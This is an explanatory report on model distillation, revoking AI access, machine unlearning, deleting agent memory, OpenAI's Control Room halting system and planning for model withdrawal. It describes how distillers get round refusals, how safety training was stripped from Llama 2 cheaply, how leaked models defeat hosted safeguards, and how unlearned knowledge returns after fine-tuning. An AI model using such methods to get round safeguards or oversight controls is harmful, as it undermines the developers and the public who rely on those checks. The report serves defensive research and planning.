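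K3 was much weaker at hacking, where government testers in Britain and the United States found it "significantly below" the newest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body.) The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation might be the reason. Fable blocks many requests about hacking, so a model trained on its answers would see few good examples. Zhipu seems to have run into this problem. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results, and moved to models it considered less protected.

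The same weakness could also mean that Moonshot put more of its own effort into programming and office work. Testers could help separate the two explanations by comparing how well K3 does on hacking problems that Fable refuses and on equally hard ones that Fable answers. If K3 did much worse on the refused problems, that would suggest it had learned from Fable. K3 has reportedly been weaker in mathematics too, and blocked answers don't explain that well, because Claude answers mathematics questions freely. The agencies list mathematics among the skills Moonshot copied, so if both reports are right, copying didn't bring K3 up to the level of the models it learned from.

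Anthropic warns against relying on refusals to keep dangerous skills out of a copy. In its experiments, models distilled from a leading model became more useful for dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. General reasoning seems to carry over. The experience with K3 and Zhipu suggests that refusals slow the transfer of a particular skill without stopping it, though Google DeepMind's researchers hoped that a model's refusals might protect a copy. The refusals also don't transfer reliably, so the copy may answer requests that the original model would block.

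The dispute over K3 is mainly about its origin. Any ability K3 got from Claude is residual capability for Moonshot, which has it because of what it copied. For everyone else, K3 is a lasting substitute. Moonshot published the weights in late July, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, so it cannot withdraw K3, just as Microsoft could not withdraw WizardLM-2. If a court found that Moonshot had trained K3 on stolen answers, it could order Moonshot to delete its copies, but people around the world would still have theirs.

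### What banning an account can still prevent

When a developer bans a laboratory's accounts, the laboratory can't use them to collect more answers. But it keeps the answers it has already saved, and any model it has trained on them works as before. If Anthropic had cut off Moonshot completely on 17 July, K3 would have been just as capable. To affect K3, Anthropic would have had to act before the data left its servers.

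A ban can still hold back the next model. A student model learns from the teacher as it was when engineers collected its answers. As the teacher improves, a laboratory that wants to keep up needs new answers, just as Soviet intelligence needed new cryptographic keys from John Walker. But bans have not fully cut off access. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Laboratories can also get answers without an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought saved conversations between other people and Claude.

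Restricting who gets access in the first place seems to work better. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which it offers only to a small group of approved organisations. But this approach keeps most customers from using the developer's best model.

### Anthropic's estimate of what its new defences achieve

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Much of the work protects Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic has also improved detection and sped up bans. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. It may therefore not apply to ordinary answers, which also help to train a student model.

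Anthropic says it has given up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away distillers, and the defences have also forced some honest developers to change their software. OpenAI has strengthened its protections too. In its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning so they can notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong and stop it.

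A 90% cut may also leave a rival with plenty of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three laboratories in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic found that distillation can greatly improve a student model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't detect, so the true reduction could be smaller than it estimates.

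Whether revoking access slows rivals depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models AI release by giving each route to an equivalent model, such as theft, distillation or independent research, a rate at which it succeeds. If the routes are independent and their rates stay constant, the average wait for an equivalent model is one divided by the sum of the rates.

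If a rival's total rate is 1 per year, it catches up after 12 months on average. If half of that rate comes from distillation and the defences reduce that half by 90%, the total falls to 0.55 and the average wait grows to about 22 months. If only a tenth of the rate comes from distillation, the total falls to 0.91 and the wait grows to just over 13 months. The agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese development is closer to the first case, and Lambert's doubts are closer to the second. Both calculations assume that collecting 90% less data makes distillation 90% less effective, which probably overstates how much the defences help.

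Anthropic could test that last assumption by training identical student models on all, a tenth and a hundredth of the data that a campaign collected, then comparing them on new problems. If the model trained on a tenth of the data did almost as well as the one trained on all of it, reducing the data a campaign collects by 90% would achieve little.

The other evidence will come from the rivals' next models. If the defences work, the Chinese models should fall further behind, mainly in programming and the other skills the campaigns targeted. Researchers would need to compare them with models from laboratories that didn't distill Claude, because a chip shortage could also slow Chinese companies. They would also need to know whether distillers had moved to another developer's model, as Zhipu did. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem and urged other developers to adopt similar defences.

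### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the lag between closed and open-weight models by finding the first closed model that scored about the same on tests as a new open-weight model, then counting the months between their releases. The most recent official estimate for hacking skills comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison included 70 tests of narrow skills, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

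American government tests give similar results across a wider range of skills. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it lagged by about six months.

K3 seems to fit the same range for hacking, despite its stronger general scores. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks, at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and K3 solved its first in July. The best closed models were still clearly better at keeping a long operation going and recovering from setbacks.

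These estimates are a few months old. Moonshot released an updated model, K3.1 Pro, in November, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger closed models. The estimates also compare only released models, so the real gap would be wider if a closed laboratory keeps a stronger model for internal use.

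## Can an AI system be made to lose what it has learned?

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as email, file storage and a web browser. It often needs passwords and confidential documents, and its owner may later want to take both back. Cancelling the passwords works much as it does for an employee. Taking back the knowledge can be easier than with a person, because the owner can delete the agent's notes or go back to an older copy of its model. Removing the knowledge becomes hard once training has put it into the model's weights.

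Suppose the company that makes the payroll software learns of the eleven flaws and uses an agent to repair them. It shows the agent a confidential report on the flaws and gives it a credential to access the server that stores the program's code. The agent finishes in a week. Many customers haven't installed the repairs yet, so the company wants the agent to lose both the credential and its knowledge of the flaws.

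### Where an agent keeps what it has seen

While the agent works, the report is in its *context*, the text a model uses to generate its next words. Reading a report doesn't change the model's weights. If the company ends the session and starts another with an empty context, the model has no more information about the flaws than it had before the job, whereas no debriefing could have made Ronald Pelton forget what he had learned.

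But many agents save notes between sessions so they don't start from nothing each time. They also write files, send messages and leave logs. The model's developer may later train a new version on records of the agent's work, which can put the report's contents into the new version's weights.

| Where the knowledge is | What removes it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | Ending the session | The agent has already copied it elsewhere |
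| Saved memory | Deleting the record and everything made from it, such as summaries and search indexes | A summary or a backup survives |
| Files, logs and messages | Finding and deleting each copy | Some copies are on other people's systems |
| Weights | Retraining without the material, or going back to a version from before the training | Retraining is expensive, and cheaper methods may only hide the knowledge |

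Some traces are hard to recognise. For example, the agent might have written itself a checklist that starts with the part of the program where most of the flaws were. The checklist doesn't mention the report, but it would still point a later user towards the flaws.

### Cancelling a credential and stopping a model

When the agent asks the code server for a file, the server checks whether the agent's credential is still valid. Like revoking a certificate, cancelling the credential works if every system that relies on it checks its validity and refuses access. The company has to cancel all the agent's credentials, including any that the agent passed to other programs.

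OpenAI applies a similar check when running the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

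If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. This is the hard-fail that most browser makers rejected. OpenAI can accept it more easily because it runs both sides of the check, and an outage would interrupt its own research rather than the public's web browsing. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate ways to shut a model down.

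Stopping a job doesn't erase anything the model has learned. Its weights, saved memory and files remain, and a job that OpenAI has paused can use them again when it resumes.

In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may still be able to use a tool after losing permission to use it. Removing the ability means changing the model's weights. In one experiment they review, researchers tried to make a model with 7 billion weights forget how to use a fifth of the tools it had learned. The model lost most but not all of its skill with those tools, as its score on them fell from 75.7 to 28.7. Its score on the others hardly changed.

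### Deleting saved memory

Deleting a record from an agent's memory often leaves copies of its contents. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents made-up private codes, had the memory system build a summary of the stored records, and then deleted the record that contained the code. A single direct question then recovered the code from the model Qwen2.5-7B in about two thirds of cases. In a parallel run, agents that had never seen the code never produced it.

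The summaries in this experiment copied the records word for word, so the code was bound to survive in them. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used more realistic summaries that kept only key facts about the user. These left out most of the secret codes, but about a fifth could still be recovered from them. Deleting only the original record did not change that fraction.

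Both teams got the recovery rate down to zero by also dealing with the summaries. Saleh and colleagues deleted or rebuilt every summary made from the deleted record. Chen and colleagues tried rewriting the summaries, deleting the affected parts, and replacing the secret with a marker. All three methods worked, but with only 50 test cases, they could have missed a failure rate of a few per cent. The survey by Xu and colleagues reports that about 10% of codes were still recoverable after rewriting in what appears to be the same experiment. Deleting the secret or replacing it with a marker is therefore safer than rewriting the summaries.

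These methods depend on knowing which summaries came from which records. Saleh and colleagues had a complete list because they built the memory system themselves. A company whose agent has been running for a year may not have one. Restoring an old backup could also bring back a deleted record.

Deletion can also fail when no copy of a secret is left. *MemCut* (2026) describes cases in which someone can piece it together from ordinary messages that never state it. The payroll company might delete its report but keep one message asking for tests with a February payslip and another about an urgent change to the tax module. Someone who read both could guess where one of the flaws was. In a related test by Saleh and colleagues, the memory held the parts of a code separately, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases.

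### Retraining without the data

A developer that has trained a model on the report needs *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has a given piece of knowledge or ability. Exact unlearning aims for the model the developer would have had without ever using the data. Because training is partly random, the formal definition requires the unlearning procedure to be exactly as likely to produce any particular set of weights as training from scratch without the data.

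The obvious way to make an AI system lose what it has learned is to retrain it without the data. An earlier method, SISA, reduces the computation this takes by splitting the training data into parts and limiting each part's influence to one component of the system. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the component that used it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a review, concludes that such approaches are generally impractical for today's largest models because even partial retraining takes too much computation.

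A developer can sometimes remove what a model learned from particular data by retraining from a copy saved before the model saw that data. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the order of the examples and every setting during a stretch of training, then reran it from an earlier copy, giving the deleted examples no influence. For a model with about 2.8 billion weights, every weight exactly matched that of a separately trained reference model.

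This works only if the developer kept the records and a clean copy from the start, and it avoids repeating most of the training only if the unwanted examples came late. If *k* examples are scattered at random through a training run, the first one comes on average 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through. To remove nine examples, the developer would have to repeat about 90% of the run, and to remove 99, about 99%. The payroll report is easier to remove if the developer used it only in last week's training. The developer can then go back to the version from the week before, though this loses a week of other improvements.

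### Changing the weights directly

Most unlearning methods for large models are approximate. They start with the trained model and adjust its weights, usually to minimise something like

*J*(θ) = λ<sub>f</sub> *L*<sub>f</sub>(θ) + λ<sub>r</sub> *L*<sub>r</sub>(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. *L*<sub>r</sub> measures the model's errors on material it should retain, and *L*<sub>f</sub> is a score that falls as the model gets worse at the material it should forget. The two λs set how much each matters.

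The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make unwanted text less likely. Too much of it can ruin the model's writing in general, because the unwanted text shares most of its words and grammar with everything else the model writes. Newer methods make smaller adjustments as the unwanted text becomes less likely. Another method, RMU, steers the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it processes unwanted text and is designed to keep that activity unchanged for other text.

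To test whether unlearning worked, researchers first check that the model had learned the material. After unlearning, they ask about it in several ways, including paraphrases, and test whether the model can still answer questions about related facts and do other tasks. They may also check whether the model still responds to the removed text as it does to text it was trained on, which can reveal that the removed text was in the training data. Finally, they try to recover the knowledge, for example by compressing the model or training it a little more.

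A model that merely refuses to answer would pass the simplest of these tests. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use "unlearning" only for results that are nearly indistinguishable from retraining without the data. They would call refusal and similar methods something else, such as "suppression". The distinction matters for revocation because suppressed knowledge is still in the weights and may come back.

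### Does the knowledge come back?

An AI model can often recover knowledge it was made to forget. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on Yi-6B, a model with about 6 billion weights, using summaries of scientific papers and computer code as the material to forget. The model's accuracy on this material started at 78.9%, and all six methods lowered it. When the researchers briefly retrained the model on the same material, accuracy returned to about 77% for two of the methods.

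When the model was made to forget one batch of material after another, its performance sometimes collapsed on everything, but retraining could restore it. More aggressive settings made the damage permanent, but they also damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. In one case, the model seemed to have permanently lost the knowledge it was meant to forget without wider harm.

Retraining a model on the forgotten material is a severe test, but it leaves some doubt about whether the model recovered hidden knowledge or learned the material again. Training on unrelated text can separate the two explanations. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes unwanted material. They used it to suppress biology knowledge that served as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological attacks,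 then trained the model further on general Wikipedia text. The protection soon stopped working. Since the new text wasn't about biology, much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

This also means that a business could undo the protection by accident, simply by adapting the model to its own documents.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

*Deep Ignorance* mainly tested a different approach, in which developers remove material about a subject before they train the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights. For the strictest version, they discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. For another version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those it labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1%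 of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the stand-in biology questions, they scored no better than chance when they couldn't compare possible answers. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't change this. The models also held up well against 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Earlier protections, added after a model had learned the material, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

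Two studies from 2026 tried to improve on this, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtering also caused a slight loss of knowledge in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

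Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. A model trained with words and phrases removed needed 13 times as much as one unlearned with RMU. A model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, so in this test ordinary document filtering was not much harder to undo than unlearning.

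In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during training. They removed medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one gradient ascent step on some of those documents. They measured how much medical text it took to undo each method in a model with about a billion weights.

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it (million tokens) |
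|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 |
| Removing documents, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Removing words and phrases | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 |

The combined method was about 20 times harder to undo than removing documents alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But Glarou and Jaggi trained the model on roughly 20 billion tokens, and undoing the combined method, their best, took only 2.09 million, about one ten-thousandth as many.

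The effect of filtering lasted through 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and only 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's study, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a filtered model could predict the text of medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, which it may learn to do largely by picking up common terms and phrases. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions, which require specific knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's combined method still had an effect on medical questions after the model had caught up at predicting articles. A developer worried about dangerous answers should give more weight to the factual tests, but neither study measured whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous project.

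Filtering has other limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of high costs, classification errors and damage to training data quality. It also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. All the models in these experiments were small, and a stronger model might work out some missing facts from what it knows about related subjects.

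### When someone hands the model the information

A filtered model can still use information it gets while working. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models answered well. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passages, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

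This weakness can be useful on a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights and in a separate database that the model could consult only for trusted users. If a user lost that trust, the developer could block their access to the database and still let them use the model.

Keeping facts outside the weights also makes them easier to delete. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examined a model designed to look up facts in a database. After researchers deleted a fact, the model almost never answered correctly with the database switched off, so it hadn't stored the fact in its weights. With the database on, the model could still recover up to 13.6% of the deleted facts in one test, because related entries pointed to the answer. The payroll company has the same problem with its agent's saved messages.

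### What a company can rely on today

Withholding information is the most reliable method if the company acts early enough. It could show the agent one flaw at a time, in sessions that save no memory, and use a contract that forbids the developer to train on the work. The agent would then retain nothing after each session.

If the developer has trained the model on the report, going back to a version saved before that training reliably removes the report from the model. The developer must also delete the newer version and check that neither the agent's saved memory nor the data for the next training run contains the report. Otherwise the restored model could read it or learn it again.

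Deleting saved memory works if the company can trace every summary, index and backup that came from the report. This is realistic for a system designed to keep track of them. With an older system, the company may do better to erase the agent's whole memory, even though it would also lose the agent's useful notes.

Approximate unlearning is the least reliable of these methods. It offers some protection on a hosted service, where users can ask questions but usually can't retrain the model freely. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to recover the knowledge, and the experiments suggest that this often takes little effort. If people have already downloaded the original weights, the developer can remove the knowledge only from its own copy.

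## How should a deployment plan count what persists?

By planning before it releases a model, a developer can limit how much users keep and how long they have to collect it. Most existing plans cover how to cut off users' access. Plans should also estimate what each group of users will have learned, saved or copied before losing access, because revocation can't take that back.

### The 2023 toolkit

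The toolkit that O'Brien and colleagues published in 2023 includes measures ranging from blocking single users to shutting a model down. Its procedure comes from computer security teams, who prepare for a break-in, watch for one, respond, and then restore service. A developer would decide in advance what triggers each response and who can order it. It would also arrange fallback systems for customers and reserve the right in their contracts to cut them off.

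Two invented cases illustrate the procedure. In one, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, which lets users build effective autonomous agents, and a political group uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In the other, a rival's model weights leak, and people use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the safeguards on a hosted model. The hosted model then gives out dangerous information, including how to develop a pathogen. Its developer considers keeping approved customers connected but cuts off everyone, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into approved accounts.

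In the second case, the developer strengthens its defences, tests the model and restores service, but does nothing about the people who already have the instructions for the pathogen. The toolkit covers how to make a model safe to offer again, but a plan also has to deal with what users received before the shutdown.

### What contracts have added

By 2026, companies had written several of these responses into their terms. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who use a model the company designates as a "Covered Model" agree that Anthropic may store and review their questions and the model's answers, even if it had promised not to keep their data. Anthropic may also suspend or end a customer's place in a programme that gives access to restricted models.

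Cloud companies ask customers for consent before enabling advanced AI models. Google Cloud requires a customer to accept a safety addendum once for each project using a model it classes as "Advanced AI". According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, the employee who accepts must have authority to bind the organisation, so the customer can't easily deny later that it agreed.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and checks it automatically for abuse. Its staff may read flagged traffic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that some business customers are exempt until 31 December 2026, and that AWS can suspend a customer who doesn't answer its questions about possible abuse.

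These records can help a developer or its cloud partner work out what a banned user took. But if the misuse began 60 days before anyone noticed, the first half of the record may be gone. The records may also be divided between companies. AWS says it doesn't share stored traffic with the companies that make the models, and ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to contracts, shows that in September AWS dropped a clause about sending some customers' content to Anthropic. This is better for customers' privacy, but if someone splits an attack between Amazon's service and Anthropic's own, each company has only part of the evidence.

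Cutting off a customer's access doesn't recover the answers a model has already given. Under the August 2025 terms for Anthropic's models in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rules, without owing anything for the customer's losses. But customers own the model's outputs, and the only consequence for them in the termination clause is that they "may no longer access the Services". Under another clause, either side can demand that the other destroy its confidential information. Outputs count as the customer's information, so the customer could use this clause to make Anthropic delete them, but Anthropic couldn't use it to make the customer do so.

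A developer could require customers to delete certain outputs of restricted models, such as lists of unrepaired flaws. Honest companies would mostly comply, and the developer could sue any company it caught keeping the files. The requirement would do little to stop criminals or to limit the use of what customers remembered.

### When the European Commission asks for a recall

The European Commission can now ask for a model's withdrawal too. It gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and finally request changes.

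*Article 93* of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the last of these powers. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk found by an evaluation, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Developers that break the Act's rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

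The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the developer's commitments binding and close the matter. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that technical talks remain the AI Office's preferred first step. This makes sense for most problems, but users can keep collecting answers during the talks. Staffing may cause further delay. Christoph calls the office significantly underresourced and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

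Withdrawing an ordinary product stops further sales, while a recall tries to retrieve what people have already bought. A developer can do both for a hosted model by refusing requests from Europe, since customers have no copy to return. Both are harder with open weights. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the law, notes that a model supplied free of charge in the course of business still counts as made available. The Commission could therefore ask a company that gives its weights away to take them down. The company could also ask other websites to remove their copies and tell everyone who had downloaded the model to delete it.

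But Article 93 applies to providers, and a provider cannot delete files from other people's computers, as Microsoft found with WizardLM-2. Car recalls work because drivers want safe brakes, and a hospital told that its downloaded model was dangerous would probably delete it for similar reasons. Someone who downloaded the model because it was dangerous would keep it.

### How to estimate the benefit of revocation

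A plan should start by naming the groups that might use the model, because they differ in what they keep after losing access and where else they can get the same capability. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, the list might include curious amateurs, experienced criminals, foreign intelligence services, rival laboratories, security researchers and ordinary businesses. For decisions about releasing weights, Commey proposes a similar audit in which reviewers name each affected group and list its other routes to the same capability.

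The developer then estimates what each group could learn, keep or copy by a given day, such as day 14 or day 60. It can measure what people keep by asking trusted testers to use the model for two weeks and hand over every file they saved. To measure what a rival laboratory could copy, it can estimate how many answers the laboratory could collect and train a student model on that many. Learning is harder to estimate, since nobody has yet published a test of what people can do with dangerous skills after losing access to a model. Until somebody does, the plan needs a high and a low estimate of learning.

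Next, the developer adds up the time it takes to notice the misuse, decide what to do, and end access. The last step can be quick, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within seven hours of the June order. Noticing and deciding may take weeks.

The developer also has to estimate when a substitute will arrive. For hacking, the best open-weight models were recently four to seven months behind closed ones, but the developer has to adjust that estimate for each group. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, according to Commey, so an amateur can't run it at home as soon as a government can. The substitute must also be good enough for the job. Commey points out that one model may replace another for finding flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

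Finally, for each day after the cut-off, the developer compares what the group could do with the model to the best it can do without it. Only the difference counts as a benefit of revocation. If access ends on day *D* and the substitute arrives later, on day *T*, the total benefit up to day *H* is

*B* = (*T* − *D*)(*F* − *R*) + (*H* − *T*)(*F* − max(*R*, *S*))

Here *F* is the daily value to the user of full access, *R* is the value of what they retain, and *S* is the value of the substitute. The first part covers the days when the user has only what they retained. The second covers the days after the substitute arrives, when they use either it or what they retained, whichever is better.

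### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A criminal group with full access to a model can do 100 units of useful work a day. After the developer cuts it off, the group can still do 35 units a day with what it learned and saved. A substitute worth 90 units a day arrives 120 days after the cut-off. The developer wants to know how much revocation achieves over the 365 days from the cut-off, so *D* is zero.

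For the first 120 days the group loses 65 units a day, or 7,800 in all. For the remaining 245 days it loses 10 a day, or 2,450. Revocation therefore removes 10,250 of the 36,500 units that full access would have provided, or 28%.

| Retained per day | Substitute arrives | Units removed | Share of 36,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Day 120 | 10,250 | 28% |
| 80 | Day 120 | 4,850 | 13% |
| 35 | Day 30 | 5,300 | 15% |

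If the group retains 80 units a day, the benefit falls by more than half. An early substitute reduces it nearly as much. The developer can reduce retention, for example by limiting how many answers the group can save, but it can rarely stop another company from releasing a substitute.

Slow detection reduces the benefit further. Suppose the 365 days start when the misuse does, and the developer takes 60 days to notice it and end access. If the group retains 35 units and gets a substitute on day 120, revocation removes 6,350 units, or 17%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the group would have had two months to learn and copy more.

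The formula simplifies in other ways. What a user retains may shrink as software companies repair flaws, or grow as the user practises. Users can also apply what they learned to the substitute model. If the group's experience lets it get 95 units a day from it when newcomers get 90, the group loses only 5 units a day after day 120. Losing 10% of the useful work also doesn't always remove 10% of the danger, since the missing 10 units might include the one step the group can't do any other way.

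### Misuse that ends before anyone notices

Counting units per day suits work that goes on for months, such as running a fraud, but it gives the wrong answer for someone who needs the model only once. Suppose a user gets a single dangerous design on day 5, and the developer discovers this and closes the account on day 14. Revocation prevents none of the harm from that design, yet the formula still shows a benefit of 26% because it counts 351 days of access that the user no longer wants.

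For this kind of misuse, the plan should estimate how many projects would still be unfinished when access ended. If 70 of 100 such projects would be finished within 14 days, a developer that needs 14 days to end access can affect at most the other 30, and some of those will be finished without the model.

An incident in April 2026 shows how long unauthorised use can last. Anthropic had announced that it would release Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited number of companies, because the model was so good at hacking. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of outsiders gained access on the day of the announcement and kept using the model regularly. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* dates Anthropic's investigation to two weeks after the announcement.

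*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when the story broke and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident went beyond a vendor's system, according to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. It isn't clear when Anthropic first learned of the problem, so it may have detected it in less than two weeks.

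On the day of Bloomberg's report, Mozilla said it had used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. Mozilla knows its own browser well and may have had the model for longer, so the outsiders would probably have found fewer in two weeks. But that was enough time to make a list of flaws to attack, and they would have kept any such list after Anthropic shut them out.

About 40 companies had permission to use the model. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of employees at those companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". A plan for a restricted model should therefore count unauthorised users as one of its groups and estimate how long they could go unnoticed.

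### What each design choice keeps from transferring

Developers can reduce what transfers by releasing a model in stages, starting with a small group. People outside the group get nothing from the model yet, and the developer can see what the early users took away before it admits more. OpenAI published the weights of the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing the model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after opening hosted access, which left little time to learn from how people used it.

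Expiring access limits how long someone can use a stolen or forgotten account. Suppose a security firm needs a model's full hacking ability for a two-week audit. If its permission ends on day 14, a thief who takes over the account on day 10 has at most four days to use it, even if nobody notices the theft. Former employees also can't use a forgotten account a year later. The developer must review each renewal, because automatic renewal would let the thief keep using the account. The firm and the thief keep whatever they found before access ended.

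Expiry also changes who has to act. To revoke open-ended access, a developer has to decide that a customer is dangerous enough to cut off and then defend that decision, whereas a fixed end date requires the customer to explain why it still needs the model. Some restricted access is still open-ended. AWS's *Anthropic — Claude Mythos 5* describes that model as a preview but gives no end date, so somebody would have to decide to withdraw it.

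Identity checks keep a model from people who fail them or won't take them. OpenAI examines each applicant's identity and intended use before giving extra access for defensive security work, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Its requirements for individuals also cover hardware security keys, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. These physical devices make it harder for someone else to use an approved account. The checks don't limit what an approved person learns, but a developer that knows its users' names can take them to court, and it can revoke one person's access without shutting out everyone else.

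Usage caps limit copying when an attacker needs many answers, but not when a single answer is enough. An attacker who needs 5,000 answers and can get only 100 a day will take 50 days, which gives the developer more time to notice. But attackers can easily avoid per-account caps by using many accounts. The three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation in February had held roughly 700 exchanges per fraudulent account on average. Many of those accounts would have stayed under a cap of 1,000 exchanges, so caps work better when the developer also checks that each person has only one account.

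Withholding reasoning traces, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, keeps some of the best training material from rivals but makes the model's answers harder for honest customers to check.

Withholding a model's weights prevents the most complete kind of transfer and makes the model's safeguards harder to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing.

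The other controls depend on this one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or restricting a model in use. Commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them. But none was adequate if a powerful state was running the model itself, because whoever runs the servers can switch the controls off or lie about them.

### A head start for defenders

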